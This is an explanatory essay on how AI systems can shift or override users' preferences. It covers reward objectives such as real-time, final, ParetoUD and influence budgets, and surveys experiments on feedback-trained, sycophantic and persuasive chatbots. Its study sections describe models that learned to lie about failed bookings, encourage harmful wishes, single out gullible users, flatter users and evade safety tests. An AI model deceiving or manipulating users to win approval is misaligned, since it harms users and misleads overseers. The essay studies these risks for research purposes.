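Maximising real-time reward can even favour an outcome that both the original and altered reward functions rank lower. Suppose someone's original function gives 5 to a day of being left alone and 0 to a day of being influenced, while the altered one gives 25 and 20. Both favour being left alone by the same margin. Yet over ten days, leaving the person alone scores 50, and influencing them on every day but the last scores 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The AI scores more by influencing them only because the altered function uses higher numbers. If these numbers measured happiness on a common scale, the change might be welcome, but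 a person's choices don't reveal such a scale, as the example of the mountain-climbing video showed.

### Trusting the person's initial wants

The AI could instead score every day by the reward function Bob had at the start. This protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, but if he starts out believing them, the AI will show him the content every day and try to win him back if he comes to doubt it. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*.

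They give the example of a therapy chatbot that learns what its user Charlie wants while he still approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would then encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have questioned them. Asking Charlie again every few months might not help, because the chatbot's encouragement could have kept his answers the same.

Relying on someone's initial wants doesn't remove the AI's reason to change those wants. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet, although he knows it might not make him happy. If he became one, he would hate it. An AI that served his initial ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him one, even though he would then value each step at a reward of −10.

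### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for the AI. Most add up $R_\theta$ over time and differ in which $\theta$ they use. The table shows what the AI does under each objective with Derek and with Bob, in the case where he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. Where the objective allows planning, the AI plans ten days ahead.

| Objective | Whose view scores each step | Bob | Derek |
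|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's view at that step | Shows him the content | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person's view at the end | Shows him the content | Pushes him into poetry, then stops at the last step |
| Initial reward | The person's view at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts | The view they would have held at that step without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
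| Constrained real-time reward | Their view at that step, but the AI may not alter how their views develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Their present view, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One view that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every view they could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

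**Final reward.** Using a person's final view is appealing because people often judge an experience more accurately in hindsight. But this objective ignores earlier objections, so a single day is enough to make influencing Bob worthwhile for the AI. The AI stops pushing Derek just before the end so that he is ambitious again when he judges the result. Training language models on human ratings resembles this objective because people rate an answer after reading it. The model can get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information.

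**Natural shifts** and **constrained real-time reward** both avoid lock-in by relying on how the person's views would have developed without the AI. Under natural shifts, the AI scores its actions by those views but can still change the person. It pushes Derek into poetry because he would have kept his ambition if left alone. Constrained real-time reward forbids the AI from affecting how the person's views develop. This rules out both manipulation and help in becoming wiser, and in most of the paper's examples it permits only inaction.

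**Myopic reward.** An AI that looks only one step ahead can't carry out a plan to persuade users gradually, but it also can't teach them anything that takes several steps. It may still use clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait, but planning further ahead could also reward the system for encouraging addictive habits. A system that seems short-sighted can also tend towards the same choices as one that plans ahead, if it picks each video by predicting how long the user will watch over a whole session and its developers keep retraining it on the results.

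Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with the **privileged reward** objective if the designers choose a good reward function. The difficulty is that someone has to make that choice for every kind of situation the AI will meet. Choosing Derek's ambition would again make him miserable.

**ParetoUD** lets the AI do only what every reachable reward function rates at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that can't be improved by one reward function without getting worse by another. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but they and present Taylor all agree that staying undecided is worst, so the AI may encourage either career. Each day of conspiracy content loses 110 by Bob's original view, so the AI must leave him alone.

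ParetoUD also becomes stricter as the AI becomes more powerful. If a tutor could make a pupil hate learning, the version of the pupil who hates learning counts as reachable and can veto the lessons, even if the tutor would never make the pupil feel that way.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no straightforward solution. Their small, invented examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would with real people. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

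### The same numbers with another story

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which will make her energetic, or leave her alone, which will keep her tired. While tired, she rates being left alone 10 and a nudge −100. Once energetic, she rates being left alone −100 and a nudge 100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she will be tired and won't want it to.

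The numbers are the same as Bob's, but many people would approve of this influence. A rule based only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so it can't get Diana to the gym without also turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if there is a correct answer in each case, the mathematical structure may not be enough to find it. They leave open whether nudging Diana is right, since she may have good reason to want to be left in peace.

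Choosing between Bob's two views is another form of choosing between compatible pairs. If we insist on a fixed reward function, we will probably say that Bob never wanted conspiracy theories and that the content disrupted his planner. We may say that Diana wanted to exercise all along and that tiredness disrupted hers. On this reading, the AI's action causes the disruption in Bob's case and removes it in Diana's. The opposite interpretations would fit their behaviour just as well.

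An AI that maximises the twisted reward, which changes when the AI manipulates the person, is in effect maximising real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues also prove that once someone has chosen an objective, a model with one fixed reward function can express it, provided its states record the whole history. Allowing rewards to change therefore makes the normative assumption easier to see, but someone still has to make it.

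One could object that the numbers leave out the facts that explain our different verdicts, such as whether the theories are false or whether Diana hired the trainer. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete, but doubt that anyone could include everything relevant. The objection seems right, and it suggests looking at how a preference changed as well as what it changed into. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a similar point about people whose moral judgements drift while they give feedback to an AI, arguing that developers need to know what caused the drift. If people are working out what they think, their later answers deserve more weight, but if their answers merely fluctuate, the training method should be robust to noise.

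### Consent before the change

Some people welcome a change that an AI causes in them. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) gives the example of one of its authors, who dislikes mushrooms but wishes they liked them. A recommender that never suggested a mushroom dish would do nothing to change that dislike. The paper therefore proposes that a system should predict how a recommendation would change its user and ask for consent first, which it compares to film classifications that warn viewers about a film's content before they watch it.

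The proposal relies on meta-preferences being more stable than ordinary preferences. Passing a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but it won't change their wish to be healthy. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that the system could get around this by changing the meta-preferences first and then asking. They don't know how easy this would be.

We might decide which preferences count by asking what people would want if they were fully informed and had time to reflect. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, reply that trusting calm reflection is itself a meta-preference (a preference about preferences), and that some people feel their true preferences emerge at more emotional moments. They add that people also care about how their preferences change. Someone may accept a taste they acquired by learning but reject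 the same taste if an AI induced it without their awareness.

Requiring prior consent works well against an AI that would cause an addiction, since few people would agree to become addicted. It also lets someone who wants to quit authorise help in advance, as Alice did with her diet. But the assistant must then refuse what the person later asks for, and it needs a way to tell a craving from a change of mind.

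Education is a harder case because pupils can agree to take a course but often can't foresee what it will lead them to value. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences that change a person's values in this way *transformative*. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that an AI that holds people to their present values may prevent such experiences.

Therapy often begins with a wish to change, so requiring prior consent usually suits it. But that requirement would not help Charlie if he refused therapy because he still approved of his unhealthy thinking. Nor would it protect Derek, who would gladly consent to becoming a poet and later regret it.

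### Approval after the change

People can't foresee what they will value, but asking them afterwards avoids this problem. One requirement in *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) for an AI that shapes preferences is that, at the end of the period, the person should not wish that some readily available alternative had happened instead.

Sharma and colleagues use a related test in their study of conversations with Claude. Under their labelling instructions, a change of values counts as distorted only if the user later rejects it and links it to something the AI said. This would include a user who felt "talked into" a moral position, but not one who regretted an action without blaming the AI. The test reduces false positives, but it can't detect manipulation so successful that the user never objects.

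Most education and successful therapy pass the test, since people are often glad afterwards of changes they once resisted. An addict's regret would show that something had gone wrong, but an addict who had stopped caring about anything else might not feel any. The altered Bob and the guilt-free Alice would both approve of what the AI did to them. Approval afterwards therefore has the same weakness as the final-reward objective, because the AI can influence the preferences used to judge its actions.

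The philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests a compromise in which people choose by a weighted combination of the values of their past, present and expected future selves. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* points out that an AI that learns only from past behaviour gives the future self no weight. In the paper's simulations, holding people more strongly to their past preferences made the population worse off, although an AI that quickly updated its model of people might avoid some of the harm.

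The compromise still requires a decision about which future selves to include. Suppose we give the altered Bob's verdict on the ten days a weight of $w$ and the original Bob's a weight of $1 - w$. Showing him the content every day is better than leaving him alone if

$$1000w - 1000(1 - w) > -1000w + 100(1 - w),$$

which means that $w$ must be above 11/31, or about 35%. With equal weights, the AI would make Bob a conspiracy theorist. Excluding the altered Bob because he would exist only through manipulation prevents this, but it assumes that we can already recognise manipulation.

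### The person's course without the AI

Another test compares how a person develops with how they would have developed if the AI had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues say that an AI influences someone's reward function if it changes the probabilities of the paths their cognitive state could take. This definition covers both good and bad influence, but an AI could treat any departure from what would have happened without it as suspect.

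In earlier work on recommender systems, Micah Carroll and others estimated how people's preferences would change naturally by supposing that they saw random recommendations. Ashton and Franklin call the reasoning promising but object that it overlooks changes users want. Random recommendations also influence people, so treating them as natural needs a justification.

The test works best for an addiction that the AI itself would cause, because the person would not otherwise have developed it. It gives the wrong answer for someone who is already addicted, whose natural course may be to stay addicted. An effective therapist also changes the patient's course, and much of the purpose of teaching is to change what pupils know and care about. The test therefore suits an AI that should not change people, such as a map application, better than one that people use in order to change.

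### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran allow an AI to change people's preferences, but only by a limited amount. They compare the AI's policy $\pi$ with a baseline $\pi_0$, and measure the distance $d$ between the average preferences that the two would produce at each time:

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big).$$

The AI must keep the sum of these distances within an influence budget $B$, and each one below a cap $\delta_{\max}$.

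The baseline can be something other than inaction. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the baseline for a tutoring system. Suppose a pupil's interest in history would be 2 out of 10 with no tutor, 5 with a human tutor and 6 with the AI, and that these levels hold for ten weeks. The AI uses 1 unit of its budget a week, or 10 in all, when measured against the human tutor, but 4 units a week, or 40 in all, when measured against no tutor. A budget of 20 would therefore permit the AI tutor only if the baseline is the human tutor.

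Because the formula adds up the distance at every step, a small lasting change eventually exceeds any fixed limit on the total, even if the pupil is delighted with it. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on how fast preferences may shift, but as written it limits how far they may be from the baseline at any time, so an AI could shift them by the full amount in one step. The formula also compares averages. If an AI were equally likely to push someone's politics far to the left or equally far to the right, the average would not move and the measured influence would be zero. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect this because it compares whole distributions.

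The budget and the later approval described above are two of five requirements. The AI should also avoid creating conflict between a person's immediate wants and their deeper values, avoid increasing their factual errors, and keep their options open when it is unsure what they want.

The rule about factual errors distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's, which the reward numbers alone could not do. If the conspiracy theories are false, the rule forbids the AI to spread them, but the AI can nudge someone to exercise without misleading them. Alice's case is harder because, once the assistant has soothed her worries, she cares less about her health, so her wants no longer conflict with her values, and she approves of the result. Only the budget could stop the assistant, unless it soothed her with falsehoods, which the rule about errors forbids.

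Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is not enough when a person is already addicted, because the preferences it protects may be part of the harm. Designers could instead use a human therapist as the baseline, for addiction and for therapy in general. An AI could then change a patient about as much as a good therapist would, but only because the designers had already judged that kind of change acceptable. Kanwal and Tran leave open the baseline, the distance measure and the size of the budget, but argue that the requirements should be stricter for systems that stay with a person longer or influence them more.

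## Evidence that AI systems shift what people appear to want

A limit on influence works only if someone can measure how far an AI has moved a person's preferences. Researchers have run many experiments on this, but they observe only behaviour, such as choices, stated opinions and ratings. Suppose the person on the sofa uses a fitness app for a month and then tells it that they love exercise. They may value exercise more, which is a changed want. They may value it as much as before but find it easier to get up, or have new beliefs about its benefits, which is a changed way of choosing. Or they may have noticed that the app stops sending reminders to people who say they love exercise, so that only their signal to the AI has changed. A change in the planner can always offset a change in the reward function, so choosing between these explanations requires an assumption about what stayed the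 same.

### Training people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make people behave more like the model used to infer their preferences, whereas most work on misspecification tries to improve the model. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a training method in which people pick the better of two pieces of behaviour and an algorithm infers a reward function from their picks.

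Participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle loses one point for each move, gains one for each coin, and gains 50 for reaching the destination. Suppose path A picks up two coins in three moves but ends eight moves from the destination, while path B picks up no coins in three moves but ends two moves away. The *partial return* model counts only the points scored along the path, so it ranks A higher, because A scores −1 and B scores −3. The *regret* model measures how far a path falls short of the best possible play. It ranks B higher, because the vehicle can finish with 45 points after B but only 41 after A, if no coins remain.

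Most RLHF algorithms assume partial return, but without intervention people tended to choose by regret. The researchers tried several ways to get people to choose according to each model. The table shows the percentage of choices that a noise-free version of the model predicted, first for a control group and then for the influenced group.

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
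|---|---|---|---|
| Display the relevant number beside each path | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Train people to use the model | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Train people, then test them in a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Change only the wording of the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In the last row, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" and the other groups answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" All four shifts towards partial return were statistically significant, but only the first two shifts towards regret were.

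Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that their interventions changed how people used their reward function but not the function itself. They could check this because they had taught everyone the scoring rules and excluded people who failed a comprehension test, so they knew the reward function in advance. Each group fitted its own target model best, and people trained on partial return fitted the regret model worse than the control group did. This suggests that the interventions did more than teach the scoring rules better, since a group that understood the rules better should have fitted both models better.

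This is good evidence that people changed how they chose, but only for a goal they adopted for the length of a game. The training also changed the question they were answering. People trained on regret had to pick the path with the highest "biggest possible final score", so they may just have been answering that question correctly. Those trained on partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 on average, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). To the extent that they applied a rule they did not believe in, the training changed only the choices they gave the algorithm.

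Still, in most of the experiments, reward functions learned from the influenced choices led to near-optimal play more often than those learned from the control group's choices. Outside the experiments, nobody would have a list of scoring rules to check whether the training had changed what people really want.

### Systems trained on approval

An AI trained to win people's approval may also learn to influence them, even if no one intends it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. A second language model wrote the users' backgrounds, and a third played the users and rated the answers. In each round, the researchers trained the model towards its highest-rated conversations and away from its lowest-rated ones.

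| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking | Good news about a booking that had in fact failed | Lie about the booking, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | A pleasant experience after a risky action | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's opinion | Endorse even extreme opinions |

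The researchers used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge how often the answers were manipulative or deceptive. In the advice setting, they could also count how often the simulated user then took the risky action. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, despite the model's earlier safety training. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, behaved the same way.

Few real people would approve of a therapist encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment, this time with only some of the users approving of harmful answers. Even when these made up 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their backgrounds and gave harmful answers only to them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

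The safeguards worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up three quarters of the training data. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful helped more, but in the booking setting the assistant then stopped lying and learned to discourage users from booking, which was harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change, and they showed none in the 2% experiment.

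Williams and colleagues call this behaviour *feedback gaming* and reserve "tampering" for deeper, more lasting effects, such as changes in a person's preferences or values. Most of their results concern changes in the feedback users give rather than in what they want. For example, a user who wrongly believes that their flight is booked gives a thumbs-up but still wants the flight. The advice setting comes closer to changing how a user chooses, because an undecided user hears only the benefits of an action and then takes it. Williams and colleagues accept that this setting is unrealistic. The experiments show what training on approval can do to an AI, but they do not measure how real people would respond, because the users are simulated and have no wants beyond their instructions.

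They also do not test the prediction that an AI which plans further ahead has more to gain from manipulation. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

### Flattery and real users

AI models often agree with and validate users regardless of the merits, a tendency known as *sycophancy*. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested its effects on people in a dispute in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict where readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read an AI's reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds.

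| Difference made by the sycophantic AI, on a seven-point scale | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far people thought they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

People also rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher for quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. In the version published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues report three experiments with 2,405 participants in total, and again find that a single conversation made people less willing to repair a conflict.

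The simplest explanation is that the sycophantic AI changed how people chose rather than what they wanted. Someone can care about a friend just as much and still not apologise, because they now believe the friend was at fault. The sycophantic AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which would encourage that belief. But someone who had come to care less about the friend could give the same answers, so the ratings alone do not rule out a change in what people wanted. The experiments measured what people intended to do, which may differ from what they later did. Both groups also heard from an AI, so part of the gap between them may have come from the non-sycophantic AI making people more willing to apologise.

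*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found no comparable effect on political opinions. In the study, 200 people discussed content moderation, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of the same model. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to be more sycophantic and one to be less sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. People changed their opinion rating in 36.1% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 38.9% with the most sycophantic one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

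This null result does not rule out a modest effect, because the study had only about 50 people per version. Everyone talked to an AI, so the study also does not show how many people would have changed their ratings anyway. The null result covers only how often ratings changed, not in which direction, and the accuracy-first AI did move people towards disagreeing with the statements, compared with the version without special instructions. People may also be more open to flattery about their own quarrels than about plastic bags.

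People were clearly less satisfied with the accuracy-first version, which they rated 3.76 out of 5, than with the version without special instructions, which they rated 4.41. In separate tests, where a user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the one without instructions 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. The ratings therefore differed without a detectable difference in how often people changed their opinions, and an AI trained on such ratings would learn to be less reliable. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions altered the AI's tone as well as how much it agreed, so people may have disliked its tone more than being contradicted.

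### Changes in stated values

Other experiments ask people directly about their values. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 adults went through three rounds of reading a dilemma, writing advice and answering a questionnaire about their values. In the second round, some discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing, while the rest read a fixed answer compiled from the same three systems. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards more personal concerns. Because the shift was brief, the conversations may have just brought some considerations to mind, changing people's answers without changing what they care about.

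*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a more durable effect. Short discussions with a chatbot made people's moral judgements either more lenient or stricter, and the changes grew over at least two weeks, whereas the effect of conforming to other people's opinions usually fades within about three days. Of the experiments described here, this one provides the best evidence that people's wants changed, because people who were only being polite to the chatbot would have had little reason to keep it up for two weeks. But a good argument can also change someone's moral judgement permanently, so the duration does not show whether the chatbot persuaded people or manipulated them.

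The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after a warning about the bias. This result is a problem for the proposal to protect users by telling them in advance how a system may change them.

Regular use can also change whom people want to talk to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They also said whether they would choose an AI, and whether they would choose a human, in a set of scenarios. The researchers report that emotional support from an AI shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. They varied the topics and whether people typed or spoke, but everyone used the chatbot, so the study can't show how much people's answers would have changed without it.

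Even if the chatbot caused the shift, people may have learned something about their own tastes. Someone who expected a chatbot to be useless and found it comforting still wants the same comfort, but has a better idea of where to get it. If they instead turned to the chatbot because daily use had made talking to friends feel like too much effort, we might judge the change differently, but they would give the same answers.

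### Users who regretted what they did

Sharma and colleagues used another version of Claude to look for signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. In 0.048% of the conversations (about 720), users appeared to have adopted a false belief as a result of the conversation. In 0.018% (about 270), they had acted in a way that seemed to conflict with their own values.

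Some of these users regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, and later made comments such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These cases are the closest that evidence from real use comes to showing an override. The users' wants seem to have stayed the same, but their actions served those wants badly, so the change was in how they chose.

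Expressed regret is only a rough guide, as in the earlier example of the sword and the phone. Many of the messages led to arguments or rejection, and people also regret messages they wrote themselves when they get an unkind reply. The users had asked for the drafts, and some asked what to do at every step. Whether Claude overrode their preferences or gave poor help with a decision they had handed over depends on the default we compare it with.

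Users who adopted false beliefs mostly did not regret them. Some came to believe in elaborate conspiracies and ended relationships or confronted people as a result. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with signs of an adopted false belief, and less often than average to those with signs of a regretted action. This supports the worry that asking users for approval afterwards misses the most successful manipulation.

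Sharma and colleagues found no cases in the December sample where Claude had distorted a user's values. Their method could detect such a case only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation, so finding none is weak evidence that there were none. For the same reason, they think their other figures are probably underestimates.

They also tested whether training would discourage such conversations. On 360 invented prompts, they used a *preference model*, which predicts human ratings and supplies the reward during training. It scored answers that took decisions out of the user's hands neither higher nor lower than other answers. Training on its scores would therefore be less of a problem than training on raw user ratings, but would do little to discourage such answers.

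### Recommender systems

Simulations of recommender systems came before most of this work. Williams and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2023 in which recommenders that maximised user feedback had an incentive to influence their users in harmful ways. Such simulations show that the incentive exists, but the size of any simulated shift depends on the researchers' assumptions about how tastes change.

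Evidence from real social media is harder to interpret. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) reviews a study in which people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage expressed more of it later. Their posts changed, but they may not have felt any angrier. Another study found that the link between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some adolescents, negative for others, and small or absent for the rest. An average effect near zero can therefore hide effects in both directions, although this study did not establish that social media caused the differences.

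Li and colleagues also explain why a long record of clicks is poor evidence of a stable preference. People choose posts partly because of their existing interests, and what they see then affects those interests. Someone who watches cooking videos every night may always have loved cooking, or may have come to love it because the feed kept showing it to them. The clicks look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a comparison group and repeated observation.

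### Telling an override from a change of mind

None of these studies fully separates an override from honest persuasion, but several include part of a design that would. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fixed the goal in advance, so they could identify a change in how people chose. *Deflecting the Value Compass* gave its comparison group AI-written advice without a conversation, which separates the effect of the conversation from the effect of reading the advice. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) randomly varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with the user over 20 daily sessions, so an effect can be attributed to this trait rather than to AI use in general. Sharma and colleagues used people's own later judgement but had no comparison group.

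A better experiment would combine these features and then let people reconsider with full information. Suppose researchers offer an exercise class to four groups of 100 people. Some hear nothing more about it, some read an accurate leaflet, some discuss the same facts with a chatbot, and some talk to a chatbot that hides the fee. Everyone then receives the full facts and can change their decision without penalty. The results might be:

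| Group | Sign up at first | Signed up after reconsidering |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 20 | 30 |
| Accurate leaflet | 30 | 30 |
| Honest chatbot | 38 | 38 |
| Chatbot that hides the fee | 50 | 38 |

The leaflet raises sign-ups from 20 to 30 by informing people, and those who had no leaflet reach the same number once they have the facts. Hiding the fee adds 12 sign-ups to the honest chatbot's 38, and the number falls back when people learn about the fee. If people's informed choices reflect what they want, those 12 sign-ups are overrides.

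The eight extra people who sign up after talking to the honest chatbot are harder to classify. The chatbot may have helped them overcome inertia, or it may have worn them down. The researchers could ask everyone beforehand which kinds of influence they would accept, and tell them afterwards exactly how the chatbot had tried to persuade them. They could also move the class to an inconvenient hour for a random half of each group. If the people who had talked to the chatbot kept attending when others with the same stated wants dropped out, their behaviour would have become less responsive to what they want. A follow-up some months later, without further contact with the chatbot, would show whether the change lasted.

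There is little reason to call this kind of influence an override if the person accepted it in advance and still endorses the result when they know how it happened, and little reason to doubt that it is one if they rejected it both before and after. Researchers cannot use the experiment to classify someone like Bob, who objected beforehand and approves now, until they decide which of his two judgements to trust.
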